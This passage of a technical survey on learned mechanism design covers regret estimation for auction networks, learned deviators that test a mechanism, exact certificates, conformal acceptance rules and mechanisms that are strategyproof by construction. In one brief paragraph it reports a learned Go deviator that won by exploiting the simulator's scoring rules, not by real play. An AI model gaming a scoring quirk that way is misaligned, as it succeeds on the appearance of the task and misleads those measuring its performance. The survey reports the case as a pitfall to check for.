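The bound can be far too low when the best lie changes several bids at once. You et al. therefore also add up the one-item gains, which gives 0.00628 in the same auction. This sum is not an upper bound on the true regret, although it was at least as large as the best estimate of it in every ALGnet auction they tested. Suppose an auction cuts a bidder's payment by 0.2 if the bidder understates its bids on both of two items, and changes nothing if it understates only one. Neither one-item lie gains anything, so the sum is zero, but the regret is 0.2. You et al. expect large errors of this kind only in auctions that strongly reward lying. A designer who is running the test to find out whether an auction does so cannot assume that the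 error is small.

The one-item lies are more useful as places to start a gradient search. For each bidder, the guided search starts from:

- the bid that combines the best lie for every item
- one bid for each item that lies about that item alone
- random variations on the combined lie
- random variations on the truthful bid
- completely random bids.

For RegretNet and ALGnet, the first two kinds were enough, so an auction with ten items needed 11 starts. RegretFormer also needed 80 of each random kind, for a total of 251. On small auctions, the guided search came within 0.00001 of the exhaustive search's result. On ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, it matched the result of the 217-hour search in 1.2 hours.

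The next table compares each network's original search with the guided one. Regret is again in thousandths. The ratios are calculated from these figures because the paper's text gives RegretFormer's largest increase here only as "over 40 times".

| Network | Bidders, items | Original search | Guided search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3, 10 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.0 |
| RegretNet | 5, 10 | 4.72 | 5.25 | 1.1 |
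| ALGnet | 3, 10 | 1.56 | 4.73 | 3.0 |
| ALGnet | 5, 10 | 2.48 | 5.19 | 2.1 |
| CITransNet | 3, 10 | 0.24 | 4.82 | 20 |
| RegretFormer | 2, 5 | 1.54 | 42.55 | 28 |
| RegretFormer | 3, 10 | 5.17 | 365.80 | 71 |

RegretNet's figures held up because its original test was already thorough. The RegretFormer in the last row had a regret budget of 0.1% of revenue, but the guided search found regret of at least 5.9% of revenue. This network appeared to earn 12% more than RegretNet, and You and colleagues think the high revenue probably comes from weaker incentive compatibility. The problem persisted with a tighter budget of 0.01%, where the guided search raised the measured regret for two bidders and two items from 0.00004 to 0.018. Even these regret figures are lower bounds, because the guided search can miss more profitable misreports.

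Ivanov and colleagues had suspected that RegretFormer's higher revenue might come from a poorer regret estimate, so they tested it with misreports found for two other networks. With three bidders and ten items, those misreports gained 0.00178, while the ones found for RegretFormer itself gained 0.00222, so they saw no sign of underestimation. But misreports tailored to one auction may not work in another, and all three sets came from the same kind of gradient search, so they could all have missed the same profitable misreports.

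### Why a mechanism's own critics are poor examiners

ReMBo's test on the traffic games has a similar weakness, because it scores the mechanism with the same critics that were used to train it. Some advice seems hard to exploit only because these critics underestimate the gain from deviating.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose a designer compares 100 mechanisms that all have a true gap of 0.10, using a critic whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.03. The mechanism with the lowest estimate will appear to have a gap of about 0.025. Every training update that follows the critic's estimates makes the same kind of selection. Using the same critic again after training repeats its errors, while a new test with independent errors would give about 0.10 on average. In Deep Incentive Design, for example, four-fifths of one measured improvement disappeared when an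 exact solver replaced the predictor used in training.

Scoring the deviation in simulated games keeps the test from showing a gain that does not exist, apart from sampling error. The test may still underestimate the gap, because a deviator that relies on a bad critic plays badly.

### A stronger test for a dynamic mechanism

A designer could test a trained mechanism as follows:

1. Freeze the mechanism, so that the deviator faces a fixed target.
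2. List every report each type of agent could make, including the truth, and add the option of staying out.
3. For each true type and each option, train new deviators from several random seeds, without reusing the critics from the mechanism's training.
4. Use a batch of simulated games to choose the best deviator for each type.
5. Score that deviator on new games, and subtract what an honest agent earns with the same types and starting states.

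The list should include the truthful report because an agent may gain by reporting honestly and then disobeying. The final two steps need separate games because the highest of several noisy scores overstates the true gain on average. If ten deviators all gain nothing and each score has a standard error of 0.005, the best one will appear to gain about 0.008.

This procedure uses the standard definition of the gap, in which an agent chooses its report knowing only its own type. Definition 2 requires a separate choice of report for every combination of types, so the tester would also have to learn the value of each report for each combination.

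In the lane-changing game, each driver has two possible destinations and can make one of two reports or stay out. Training with five seeds for each of these six combinations takes 30 runs per driver, or 900 for all 30 drivers. That would be too slow to repeat after every update of the mechanism, but this test runs only once, at the end. One network that takes the driver's number, type and report as inputs could replace many of the separate runs. Testing only one driver would be risky, since the mechanism may treat early and late entrants differently. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes an AI player for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trains a separate deviator for each seat at the table.

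Researchers who train game-playing agents already use most of these steps. In games too large to solve, *NashPG* (2025) trains a new deviator with PPO for 10,000 updates against each frozen policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that PPO deviators, trained until they stopped improving, eventually won more than half their games against every method tested. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which concerns systems with thousands of agents, uses three deviators and keeps the highest score. Two are trained with different learning algorithms, and the third takes the action a critic rates highest. ReMBo's deviation critic could supply a deviator of this third kind, as long as the deviator's score comes from simulated games.

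### A working tester for dynamic auctions

Thoma, Curry and colleagues (2023) built a tester of this kind for auctions with several rounds in *Learning Best Response Policies in Dynamic Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They freeze the other bidders' policies, and the state of the deviator's decision process consists of its own type and everything it has seen so far. The history is included because past prices are clues to the others' values.

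The tester uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. It also relabels recorded rounds with other types, as suggested earlier for ReMBo's critics, because a bid that was a mistake for one type may be ideal for another.

In one test, three bidders compete for two identical items, sold one at a time. The highest bidder in each round pays its bid and leaves. If two bidders bid their true values, the third does best by losing the first round on purpose. The first winning price is an upper limit on the remaining opponent's value, so in the second round the deviator bids that price or half its own value, whichever is lower. This strategy earns 0.1458 on average, while bidding truthfully earns nothing. The learned deviator earned 0.1442, or 99% of that amount. In a procurement auction against a truthful rival, the learned deviator earned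 0.881 out of a possible 0.9.

These results show that a learned deviator can find a strategy that sacrifices one round to gain information for the next. But the auctions have at most two rounds and three bidders, and were chosen because their best responses were already known.

### Calibrating the deviator

Testing a learned deviator on a game whose best response is known shows how much the deviator misses. In a small game with the other agents' policies held fixed, dynamic programming finds the exact best response by working backwards from the final decisions. *NashDreamer* (2026) computes it on the true game, even though its agents learn from an approximate model, so errors in the model don't affect the score. A designer could compute the exact best response for a lane-changing game with two or three drivers, then train the deviator on the same game and compare the two.

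Calibration can also use larger games. Software released by Rudolph and colleagues computes exact exploitability for each of their five large games in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. These games have no mechanism or misreports, so they test the learning algorithm but not the whole procedure.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) did this kind of calibration in *Approximate Exploitability* for a deviator that combines a neural network with search. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain the deviator found against several fixed policies.

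| Game | Fixed policy | Share of the gain found |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Random play | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained agent | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Random play | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained agent | 93% |
| Simplified no-limit Texas hold'em | Always fold | 100% |
| Simplified no-limit Texas hold'em | Random play | 99% |
| Simplified no-limit Texas hold'em | Always call | 69% |

The share of the gain that the learned deviator found varied from 69% to 100% within one game, so a designer cannot correct for missed gains by multiplying by a fixed factor. The lowest share came against a very simple opponent that calls every bet. An older poker test found 99% of the gain against that opponent but only 65% against random play. Running both tests and keeping the higher score would have found at least 98% in all three hold'em cases, which supports using different kinds of deviators.

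A deviator can also fail completely. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained one against successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program. It learned to beat an early version but none of the later ones. They think it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The later versions were still beatable, since even the fully trained program could not defeat the stronger settings of the chess engine Stockfish. A deviator in a traffic game would face the same difficulty if several steps of a lie had to go right before the lie brought any benefit. Training it first against an early, more exploitable version of the mechanism might help.

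In Go, the same method produced a deviator that won by steering the game towards positions where its opponent passed too early and lost under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and awarded the win to the opponent. A designer should therefore check how a deviator succeeds, because it may be exploiting a quirk of the simulator and might not succeed outside it.

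Timbers and colleagues suggest reporting how much training a deviator needs as well as how much it gains. In Go, the exploit took longer to learn when the opponent had more computing time per move. A lie that takes ten million simulated journeys to find is less urgent to fix than one that takes a thousand, although one driver who finds it can tell everyone else.

### Sampling error and search error

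A measured gap can be wrong because the test used too few games or because the deviator was not good enough. More games fix only the first problem. If each gain lies between 0 and 1, and $n$ independent samples have an average gain of $\hat g$, Hoeffding's inequality states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true average gain of these deviations is at most

$$\hat g+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

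With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.012. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 1.5 million samples. In an auction test, gains are never negative if the search can fall back on the truthful bid. In a simulated journey, a deviator may do worse than an honest driver, so the gain lies between $-1$ and 1 and the margin doubles.

Thoma, Curry and colleagues report a clear case of sampling error. Their deviator scored 0.262 against opponents playing equilibrium strategies, although no strategy can earn more than 0.25 on average against these opponents. With the 4,000 samples they used, the margin is 0.019 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an excess of 0.012 is unsurprising.

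The margin covers only the deviations that the search found. In tests by You and colleagues, which averaged regret over 10,000 samples, increasing the search from 100 to 2,000 steps raised ALGnet's measured regret 33-fold. With 100 steps, a million samples would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have been far too low.

A type that occurs once in a hundred games appears only about 100 times in 10,000 samples, so the margin for that type alone widens to 0.12. Sampling each type separately avoids this problem.

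No comparable formula exists for search error, but a designer can look for it by planting a flaw. For example, the designer could alter a copy of the mechanism so that one false report makes the other drivers clear a lane at the third decision point, calculate how much a driver could gain from that report, and check whether the deviator finds the flaw. A deviator that finds it may still miss others, but one that misses it provides little evidence about the original mechanism.

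### What a test with one deviator leaves out

Even a deviator that finds an exact best response tests only whether one agent can gain by lying while the others stay honest. A second-price auction passes that test, but two bidders can still gain by colluding. Suppose the only two bidders value the item at 10 and 7. If both are honest, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If the second bids 0, the first pays nothing and gains 10, so the two have an extra 7 to split. To test for such deals, a designer could let one deviator control both agents and reward it with their combined gains. Thirty drivers form only 435 pairs, so a designer could check every pair, though not every larger group.

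A deviator may also need memory. In the auction with two identical items, the best strategy that ignores the first price earns about 0.141 (calculated), while one that uses it earns 0.1458. The difference is small because there is only one price to remember. Under ReMBo's public advice, a deviator gains nothing from remembering earlier moves, because it knows the others' policies and those policies depend only on the current state. If the advice were confidential, earlier moves would reveal something about the others' types.

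The mechanism may also have a memory. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a poker player that adapts from hand to hand. Freezing its memory and calculating a best response measures how exploitable it is in a single hand. Measuring its value over repeated play requires running the whole adaptive player through complete sessions. A routing app that retrains on its users' reports would also need the second kind of test, because a driver might lie today, even at a small loss, to change the advice the app gives next month. A test on the frozen app would not detect this.

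Real agents also do not stay honest while one of them experiments. In Stag Hunt, the rule that recommends stag only when both players prefer it has no incentive gap. But if a player's partner ignores the advice and hunts rabbit with probability $q$, following the advice to hunt stag earns $3(1-q)$, compared with 1 from hunting rabbit. The player therefore does better by hunting rabbit once $q$ exceeds two-thirds. A designer could repeat the test with some of the other agents disobeying, or let all agents learn at once from an honest start and see whether they remain honest.

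Finally, the population may change. The first Chicken rule above gives player 1 an average gap of 0.02 when one player in ten is risk-averse. If half become risk-averse, the gap rises to 0.5 under the same rule. A strategyproof rule does not have this problem, because no agent can gain by lying at any combination of types. But a rule that is strategyproof for one number of agents can be manipulable for another.

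Thach, Liu and colleagues found a rule like this in *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025). People report where they live along a line, and a planner places two facilities, such as clinics, to keep the weighted average distance to the nearest one low. A language model writes candidate rules as short programs, and an evolutionary search keeps the best. One successful rule splits the reports into a left and a right half and places a facility at the weighted median of each, the point that divides that half's weight in two. The test used five people, one with a weight of 5 and the rest with a weight of 1. In that setting, the rule always chooses the first and fourth positions from the left, and nobody can gain by lying.

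Thach and colleagues give a counterexample with six people, at positions 0, 1/13, 10/13, 11/13, 12/13 and 1. The first three each have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1. Honest reports put the facilities at 1/13 and 12/13, so the third person is 2/13 from the nearest one. If she reports 11.5/13 instead, she is counted among the three rightmost people, and her weight of 5 moves the second facility to 11.5/13, which is 1.5/13 from her true position.

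The original test tried ten misreports per person on each of 1,000 sets of positions. A test of that size could easily miss this lie even if it included these six people's positions. The third person gains only by reporting a position between 11/13 and 12/13, and ten uniformly random misreports would all miss that interval 45% of the time. Thach and colleagues note that zero measured regret on a finite sample does not prove a rule strategyproof. They could construct the counterexample because the rule is a short program, which a person can read much more easily than the weights of a neural network.

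## Certificates, statistical bounds and mechanisms truthful by construction

For some mechanisms, a designer can offer stronger assurance than a search that found no profitable lie. An exact solver can compute the best lie in a small auction network, and a statistical rule can limit how often an auction with high regret goes ahead. A designer can also restrict the mechanism so that truthful reporting is always optimal and no search is needed.

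### Computing the best lie exactly

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gradient search in RegretNet's test with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Given every bidder's true values, the solver finds the bid that earns one bidder the most utility. Subtracting the bidder's utility from bidding truthfully gives its exact regret at those values, whereas gradient search gives only a lower bound.

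This works because a network of ReLU units consists of linear pieces. Suppose a unit's input $\hat x$ lies between $-1$ and 2, and its output is $x=\max(0,\hat x)$. The program adds a variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1, with the constraints

$$x\ge 0,\qquad x\ge\hat x,\qquad x\le 2\delta,\qquad x\le\hat x+1-\delta .$$

If $\delta=0$, they force $x=0$ and allow only inputs up to zero. If $\delta=1$, they force $x=\hat x$. Each such unit can double the number of cases the solver must check, and these networks have 128 units per hidden layer. Curry and colleagues therefore added a training term that encourages units to stay always on or always off, because such units need no $\delta$. With one bidder and two items, this cut the average solving time from 25.6 to 7.2 seconds.

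The original RegretNet does not fit into such a program because it turns scores into allocation probabilities with softmax, which uses exponentials. Curry and colleagues instead used sparsemax, which picks the valid set of probabilities closest to the scores. It turns scores of 1.0 and 0.4 into 0.8 and 0.2, and scores of 2 and 0 into 1 and 0.

Payments cause a further difficulty because RegretNet multiplies a payment fraction by the reported value, and both depend on the bid. A solver can handle such products, but often slowly. Instead, the network can output payments directly, with a penalty for overcharging during training. This reduced the solving time for one bidder and two items from 7.2 to 0.034 seconds, but the architecture no longer guaranteed individual rationality. In about 5.5% of sampled cases, an honest bidder paid more than its allocation was worth, though never by more than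 0.0053.

| Bidders, items | Individual rationality | Average regret found by gradient search | Average certified regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Built in | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 1, 2 | Trained | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 2, 2 | Built in | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 2, 2 | Trained | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The two-bidder rows are for the first bidder. Across all the networks in these two settings, gradient search found between 53% and 84% of the certified regret.

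Each certificate covers one bidder at one combination of values. Curry and colleagues certified 1,000 random combinations, so their average regret has no search error but still has sampling error. Regret in these auctions could be as high as 2, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.077 on the average at 95% confidence, which is much larger than the averages. A few combinations with two bidders had a regret of about 0.1.

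Solving time also limits the method to small auctions. With two bidders and three items, one certificate took 161 seconds on average, so 10,000 certificates would take almost 19 days on the same computer. Adding items generally increases solving time more than adding bidders does, because the solver searches over only one bidder's bids. The largest auction tested had three bidders and three items, while the tests by You and colleagues went up to ten items.

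### Rejecting auctions that look risky

Over 10,000 test auctions, one RegretNet with two bidders and three items had an average regret of 0.011 but a maximum of 0.164. Maor Lotan, Talgam-Cohen and Romano (2024), in *Conformalized Strategy-Proof Auctions*, keep the trained network but do not use its outcome when the bids suggest high regret.

A second network reads the bids and predicts $\hat r$, the largest regret of any bidder. Since the prediction may be wrong, the designer measures its errors on $K$ auctions not used in training:

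1. For each of these calibration auctions, subtract the predicted regret from the actual regret.
2. Sort the errors and let $q$ be the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest.
3. Accept a new auction only if $\hat r\le\ell-q$, where $\ell$ is the highest regret the designer will tolerate.

With 999 calibration auctions and $\alpha=0.01$, $q$ is the 990th smallest error. If $q$ is 0.008 and the limit is 0.025, the rule accepts predictions of up to 0.017.

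The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\text{the rule accepts the auction and its regret exceeds }\ell\big]\le\alpha .$$

An accepted auction can exceed the limit only if its actual regret exceeds the prediction by more than $q$. If the new auction and the calibration auctions are independent draws from the same distribution, the new auction's error is equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ errors, so the chance that it exceeds $q$ is at most $\alpha$. The argument works for any auction network and any predictor, although a poor predictor leads to more rejections.

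Maor Lotan and colleagues present this as a bound for accepted auctions, but their proof bounds the probability that an auction is both accepted and over the regret limit. If the rule accepts 89% of auctions and $\alpha$ is 1%, up to 1.1% of the accepted auctions could exceed the limit. If it accepted only 5%, up to 20% of them could.

The guarantee fails if the distribution of bids or values changes after calibration. It also requires the actual regret of every calibration auction. If a gradient search estimates the regret, the guarantee covers only the regret that the search can find. In small auctions, the integer program could compute the actual regret exactly.

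| Bidders, items | Regret limit | Highest regret, all auctions | Highest regret, accepted auctions | Share accepted | Revenue, RegretNet alone | Revenue with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.025 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 89% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 2, 3 | 0.035 | 0.164 | 0.032 | 94% | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 3, 5 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.055 | 93% | 2.93 | 2.67 |

The revenue with the rule appears to be an average over accepted auctions. If so, and if rejected auctions earn nothing, the auction with two bidders and two items earns 0.82 on average. Selling the two items separately by Myerson's method earns 0.83 and is strategyproof.

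Rejection also creates a new reason to lie. Suppose a bidder would gain 0.3 from the network's outcome, but the honest bids lead to a rejection. The bidder may bring the predicted regret below the cutoff by changing its bid slightly, and gain almost 0.3. The calibration does not capture this incentive because it measures only what bidders can gain from the auction network itself.

### A network in which truth is always optimal

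In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) restrict their network so that no choice of weights can make lying profitable. They call the mechanism Strategyproof SMM, after the smooth min-max network it uses.

In their setting, a provider has a limited number of units of several resources, such as processors or charging points, and one task arrives in each time slot. Its owner reports the task's value, its duration and how many units of each resource it needs. The provider must accept or reject the task at once, without knowing what will arrive later. Owners get no value from a partly completed task, so an owner who understates the task's duration or resource needs gains nothing if the task is accepted and may still have to pay.

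Learning helps because a low-value task can block a high-value one. In the main example, low-value task C needs resource 1, while high-value task A needs resources 1 and 2. The provider should accept C when resource 2 is busy, because A cannot run then, but should often reject C when resource 2 is free, to keep resource 1 for A. The same applies to low-value task D, which needs resource 4, and high-value task B, which needs resources 3 and 4.

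A linear score cannot represent both pairs. Suppose it adds $w_2$ when resource 2 is busy and $w_3$ when resource 3 is busy, whichever task has arrived. Accepting C when only resource 2 is busy, but not when only resource 3 is, requires $w_2>w_3$, and the reverse pattern for D requires $w_3>w_2$.

Strategyproof SMM instead trains a network to estimate $\Delta$, the expected future welfare from accepting the task minus that from rejecting it. The provider accepts when $\Delta\ge0$. For truth to be optimal, $\Delta$ must never fall when the reported value rises, and never rise when the reported duration or demand rises. Dehghan and colleagues build this into the network's central formula,

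$$f=e^{-\beta}\,\mathrm{smin}_k\,\mathrm{smax}_h\,\zeta_{kh}+\gamma+f_{\text{ctx}},\qquad \mathrm{smax}(\zeta)=\log\sum_h e^{\zeta_h},$$

where $\zeta_{kh}$ is the output of linear unit $h$ in group $k$. There are six groups of six units. The formula takes a smooth maximum within each group and then a smooth minimum across the groups. Duration and demand enter with their direction reversed, and the weights on all reported quantities are exponentials, so they are always positive. Each unit's output therefore moves in the required direction when a report changes, and taking maxima and minima preserves that direction.

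The term $f_{\text{ctx}}$ comes from an ordinary network whose only inputs are the time and which resources are busy. The network needs no restriction because the owner reports neither input. A final non-decreasing function converts $f$ into $\Delta$.

### Training by fitted SARSA

The name SARSA stands for state, action, reward, next state and next action. Unlike Q-learning, SARSA bases its Bellman target on the next action that the current policy actually chose, including any random exploration:

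$$y=R+Q(s',a').$$

Here $R$ is the task's value if the provider accepts it and zero otherwise, except that randomly chosen acceptances earn no reward. Rewards are not discounted. After every 20 simulated episodes, the "fitted" version freezes the network, calculates targets for the stored transitions and then trains the network towards them. Training lasts 8,000 episodes, during which the exploration rate falls from 10% to zero.

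In ReMBo, an error in the critics can make a profitable lie look unprofitable. Here, a badly trained network may reject valuable tasks, but owners still have no reason to lie.

### Calculating the payment

The owner of an accepted task pays its critical value, the lowest reported value at which the provider would have accepted it, given its reported duration and demand. This threshold has no simple formula, so the algorithm finds it by bisection. It keeps one value that the network rejects and a higher one that the network accepts, and repeatedly replaces one of them with their midpoint, depending on whether the network accepts the midpoint. Twenty-five halvings narrow the interval to less than a millionth for values up to 24.

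Ordinary computer arithmetic could get the sign of $\Delta$ wrong near the threshold, so the algorithm calculates a small interval that is certain to contain the exact output. If this interval contains both negative and positive numbers, it repeats the calculation with greater precision. The owner pays the upper end of the final bisection interval, plus a tiny correction.

The correction prevents rounding from making a more demanding report cheaper. Dehghan and colleagues illustrate this with exact thresholds of 5.000 for a short task and 5.004 for a longer one, and a search tolerance exaggerated to 0.01. The search might return 5.010 and 5.004, which reverses their order. Adding 0.01 for each extra unit of duration or demand gives 5.030 and 5.034, which restores the order. With the real tolerance of a millionth, the payment in the main example is within about 0.00002 of the exact threshold.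 The published experiments omit this correction, but the complete mechanism includes it.

### Why no misreport pays

Suppose, for illustration, that the critical value is 5 for a task's true duration and demand. Overstating the duration raises it to 6, and understating the duration lowers it to 3.

| Report | Owner's gain if the true value is 8 | Owner's gain if the true value is 4 |
|---|---|---|
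| The truth | $8-5=3$ | Rejected, 0 |
| Value of 20 | $8-5=3$ | $4-5=-1$ |
| Value of 2 | Rejected, 0 | Rejected, 0 |
| True value, duration too long | $8-6=2$ | Rejected, 0 |
| True value, duration too short | $0-3=-3$ | $0-3=-3$ |

The general proof follows the same cases. The reported value affects whether the provider accepts the task but not the price, so a false value can only make the owner lose a worthwhile deal or pay more than the task is worth. Overstating duration or demand cannot lower the price, because the network is monotone. Understating either leaves the task unfinished, so the owner gets no value and may still have to pay. No false report does better than the truth, whatever earlier owners reported, and later reports cannot change the decision, so the mechanism is strategyproof. It is also individually rational, because an honest owner never pays more than the task is worth.

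Monotonicity in value alone would not guarantee truthfulness. If overstating the duration lowered the threshold to 3, the owner with a value of 4 could gain 1 by doing so.

### Where the neural rule helped

In the example with two pairs of tasks, the trained network achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on welfare calculated with knowledge of every arrival. A linear learner achieved 93.8%, and first-come, first-served achieved 89.0%. Dehghan and colleagues also tested four other streams of tasks. Each figure in the table is a percentage of either the best possible welfare or an upper bound on it.

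| Stream | Neural rule, reinforcement learning | Neural rule, best imitation method | Linear learner | Best hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs | 97.8 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 97.3 |
| Small, one resource | 94.2 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Large, one resource | 91.2 | 96.0 | 88.8 | 96.0 |
| Continuous | 81.2 | 84.8 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Complementary | 95.3 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 95.6 |

With reinforcement learning, the neural rule lost to the linear learner on two streams and to at least one hand-written rule on four. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the hand-written rules had an advantage because Dehghan and colleagues tuned them on the same episodes used to score them. A designer should still try a simple rule first. The best hand-written rule on the continuous stream was a single posted price per unit of resource and time, which is strategyproof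 without a neural network. The linear learner trained in 51 seconds on the two-pair stream.

Imitation trains the same network to copy the decisions of another rule, called the teacher. The teacher need not be strategyproof, because the provider uses only the monotone network and its critical payments. Copying a hand-written rule on the two-pair stream took 261 seconds, about 89 times faster than reinforcement learning, which took 23,255 seconds. The imitation time does not include the search for a good teacher. On the other four streams, the best imitation method also achieved higher welfare than reinforcement learning, so the network could represent better rules than reinforcement learning found.

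The guarantee doesn't determine how much owners pay. On the two-pair stream, payments were more than 94% of total welfare under the neural rule and about a third under the linear learner.

### What the misreport search found

Dehghan and colleagues also searched for profitable lies, trying 21 evenly spaced values along with false durations or a false demand for one resource. They included two control networks, one with no monotonicity restriction and one that is monotone only in value. After training, they found no profitable lie in any network, including both controls.

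The final unrestricted network accepted every feasible task and charged nothing, so owners had no reason to lie. At its worst checkpoint during training, however, owners could profit from a lie in 43% of the states tested, compared with 29% for the network monotone only in value. The fully monotone networks had no profitable lies at any checkpoint. Testing only the final networks would therefore have shown no difference between those with a guarantee and those without one. For this reason, Dehghan and colleagues treat the search as a check on their code, not as proof.

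The proof assumes that the provider observes when each task arrives and that each owner takes part only once. An owner who could delay a task worth 6 until its threshold fell from 8 to 5 would gain 1. Dehghan and colleagues leave delayed arrivals and repeated participation to future work.

### Affine maximizers

Strategyproof SMM makes a yes-or-no decision about each owner. In *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024) handle sequences of decisions that affect several agents at once. Each agent reports its reward function once, and the mechanism then takes every action in a Markov decision process.

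An affine maximizer chooses the policy that maximises a weighted sum of the agents' rewards plus a bonus, or boost, for certain actions. Let $R_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s expected total reward under policy $\pi$, $w_i$ its weight and $B(\pi)$ the expected total boost. The mechanism chooses $\pi^*$ to maximise $\sum_i w_iR_i(\pi)+B(\pi)$, using the reported rewards. Write $A_{-i}(\pi)$ for the same sum without agent $i$. The agent pays

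$$p_i=\frac1{w_i}\Big(\max_\pi A_{-i}(\pi)-A_{-i}(\pi^*)\Big),$$

which is the weighted loss that its presence causes the others, including any lost boost. Its utility is therefore

$$R_i(\pi^*)-p_i=\frac1{w_i}\Big(w_iR_i(\pi^*)+A_{-i}(\pi^*)-\max_\pi A_{-i}(\pi)\Big).$$

Agent $i$'s report does not affect the last term. The other two terms add up to what the mechanism maximises when the agent is honest, so lying cannot lead to a policy that is better for the agent.

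When every weight is 1 and there are no boosts, this is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which maximises reported welfare. Boosts let the designer pursue other goals. Suppose two buyers value an item at 0.8 and 0.3. VCG sells it to the first buyer for 0.3. If the outcome in which the seller keeps the item has a boost of 0.5, the first buyer still wins but pays 0.5, so the boost acts as a minimum price.

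Curry and colleagues train the weights and boosts, then calculate the best policy for each set of reports by linear programming. When three buyers each wanted one of two identical items, revenue rose from 0.50 under VCG to 0.68 with the trained mechanism. With five buyers, competition already kept prices high, and revenue rose by less than 1%. In a task-scheduling problem, the work finished 2% to 17% sooner under the trained mechanisms than under VCG.

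The proof requires exact planning. If the planner finds a policy whose weighted total is 0.02 below the maximum, an agent with a weight of 1 could gain up to 0.02 by lying. Linear programming avoids this error when the mechanism can list every state and action, as in these experiments. Deep reinforcement learning could handle larger problems, but its planning error could let agents gain by lying.

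Individual rationality holds only on average over the random events in the process, so an honest agent can still lose in an unlucky run. Affine maximizers are also a restricted class, although Roberts' theorem shows that they are the only strategyproof mechanisms when there are at least three possible outcomes and the agents' rewards can take any form.

### Learning VCG payments from data

Computing agent $i$'s VCG payment requires the values of two policies: the one that is best for all agents together and the one that would be best if agent $i$ were absent. The second is hard to learn from experience because the mechanism never has to follow it.

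In *Pessimism meets VCG*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate both values from $K$ recorded episodes. They prove that the most an agent can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $K^{-1/3}$, apart from errors in optimisation and in the functions used to represent values. Halving this part of the bound therefore takes eight times as much data. The bound is useful only if the records cover the relevant policies well. Because some uncertainty remains, the designer must also choose between a low estimate of the payment, which favours the agents, and a high one, which favours the seller.

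Leon and Etesami (2025) present an algorithm that learns the payments while the auctions are running in *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments*. The market never resets, so the effects of an earlier policy persist after the seller changes it. The algorithm keeps each new policy for a while without charging anyone, then charges the estimated VCG payments for a longer period. The share of rounds without charges shrinks toward zero over time. The algorithm also keeps trying every allocation, which helps it estimate policies it isn't using. This requires the strong assumption that the market can move from any state to any other in a single step.

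Their truthfulness guarantee limits a bidder's average gain from misreporting over infinitely many rounds, provided that the other bidders keep their bidding strategies fixed. A bidder could still gain 1 in each of the first 10,000 rounds, because a finite total doesn't affect the long-run average. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than strategyproofness for a bidder who plans to leave.

### The price of each guarantee

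| Method | What it guarantees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | Exact regret for one bidder at one combination of values | A small network made of linear pieces |
| Acceptance rule | A limit on how often it accepts an auction with high regret | Known regret on calibration auctions, and no change in the distribution |
| Monotone network with critical payments | Strategyproofness for any weights | Payments, and owners who make one report and want only complete service |
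| Affine maximizer | Strategyproofness for any positive weights and any boosts | Payments, exact planning, and a mechanism that takes every action |
| Learned VCG | Small gains from lying with enough data or in the long run | Payments, good coverage of possible policies, and a mechanism that takes every action |

### Why a recommender without money needs penalties and tests

A critical payment separates owners by what they are willing to pay. At a price of 5, an owner who values the service at 8 wants it, and an owner who values it at 4 does not. Without the price, both would report 8. The provider could then ignore the reports, which would reduce welfare, or keep using them, which would reward the owner who lied.

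The game of Chicken shows what ReMBo loses by having no payments. Under the first rule discussed earlier, a risk-averse player 1 who meets another risk-averse player earns 1 by telling the truth and 3 by claiming to be risk-taking. The mechanism could charge player 1 a fee of 2, in the same units as the payoffs, for claiming to be risk-taking when player 2 reports being risk-averse. Lying would then earn 1, the same as telling the truth. A player 1 who really is risk-taking would also earn 1 after the fee, and could do no better by claiming to be risk-averse, because player 2 would then dare. Player 2 never gains by lying under this rule. The fee would therefore reduce the incentive gap to zero, which no deterministic rule without payments can do in this game.

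Payments would not make every recommender truthful so easily. Critical payments need an order in which some reports are more demanding than others, and a driver's two possible destinations have no obvious order. Agents also choose their own actions after receiving advice. The truthfulness proof for affine maximizers assumes that the mechanism carries out its chosen policy, so it does not cover an agent who reports honestly and then disobeys the advice.

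In some narrow problems, a rule can make truthful reporting optimal without using money. If a planner places one clinic at the median of people's reported homes on a line, nobody can bring it closer to their own home by lying, because a false report either leaves the median where it is or moves it further away. No comparable rule is known to give good routes in ReMBo's traffic games.

The acceptance rule needs no payments and works with any mechanism, so a designer could adapt it to withhold advice when the predicted incentive gap is too large. But calibrating it would require solving for the best deviation in each sample game to find the true gap. For a recommender like ReMBo, the designer has to penalise profitable deviations during training and then search for any that remain.
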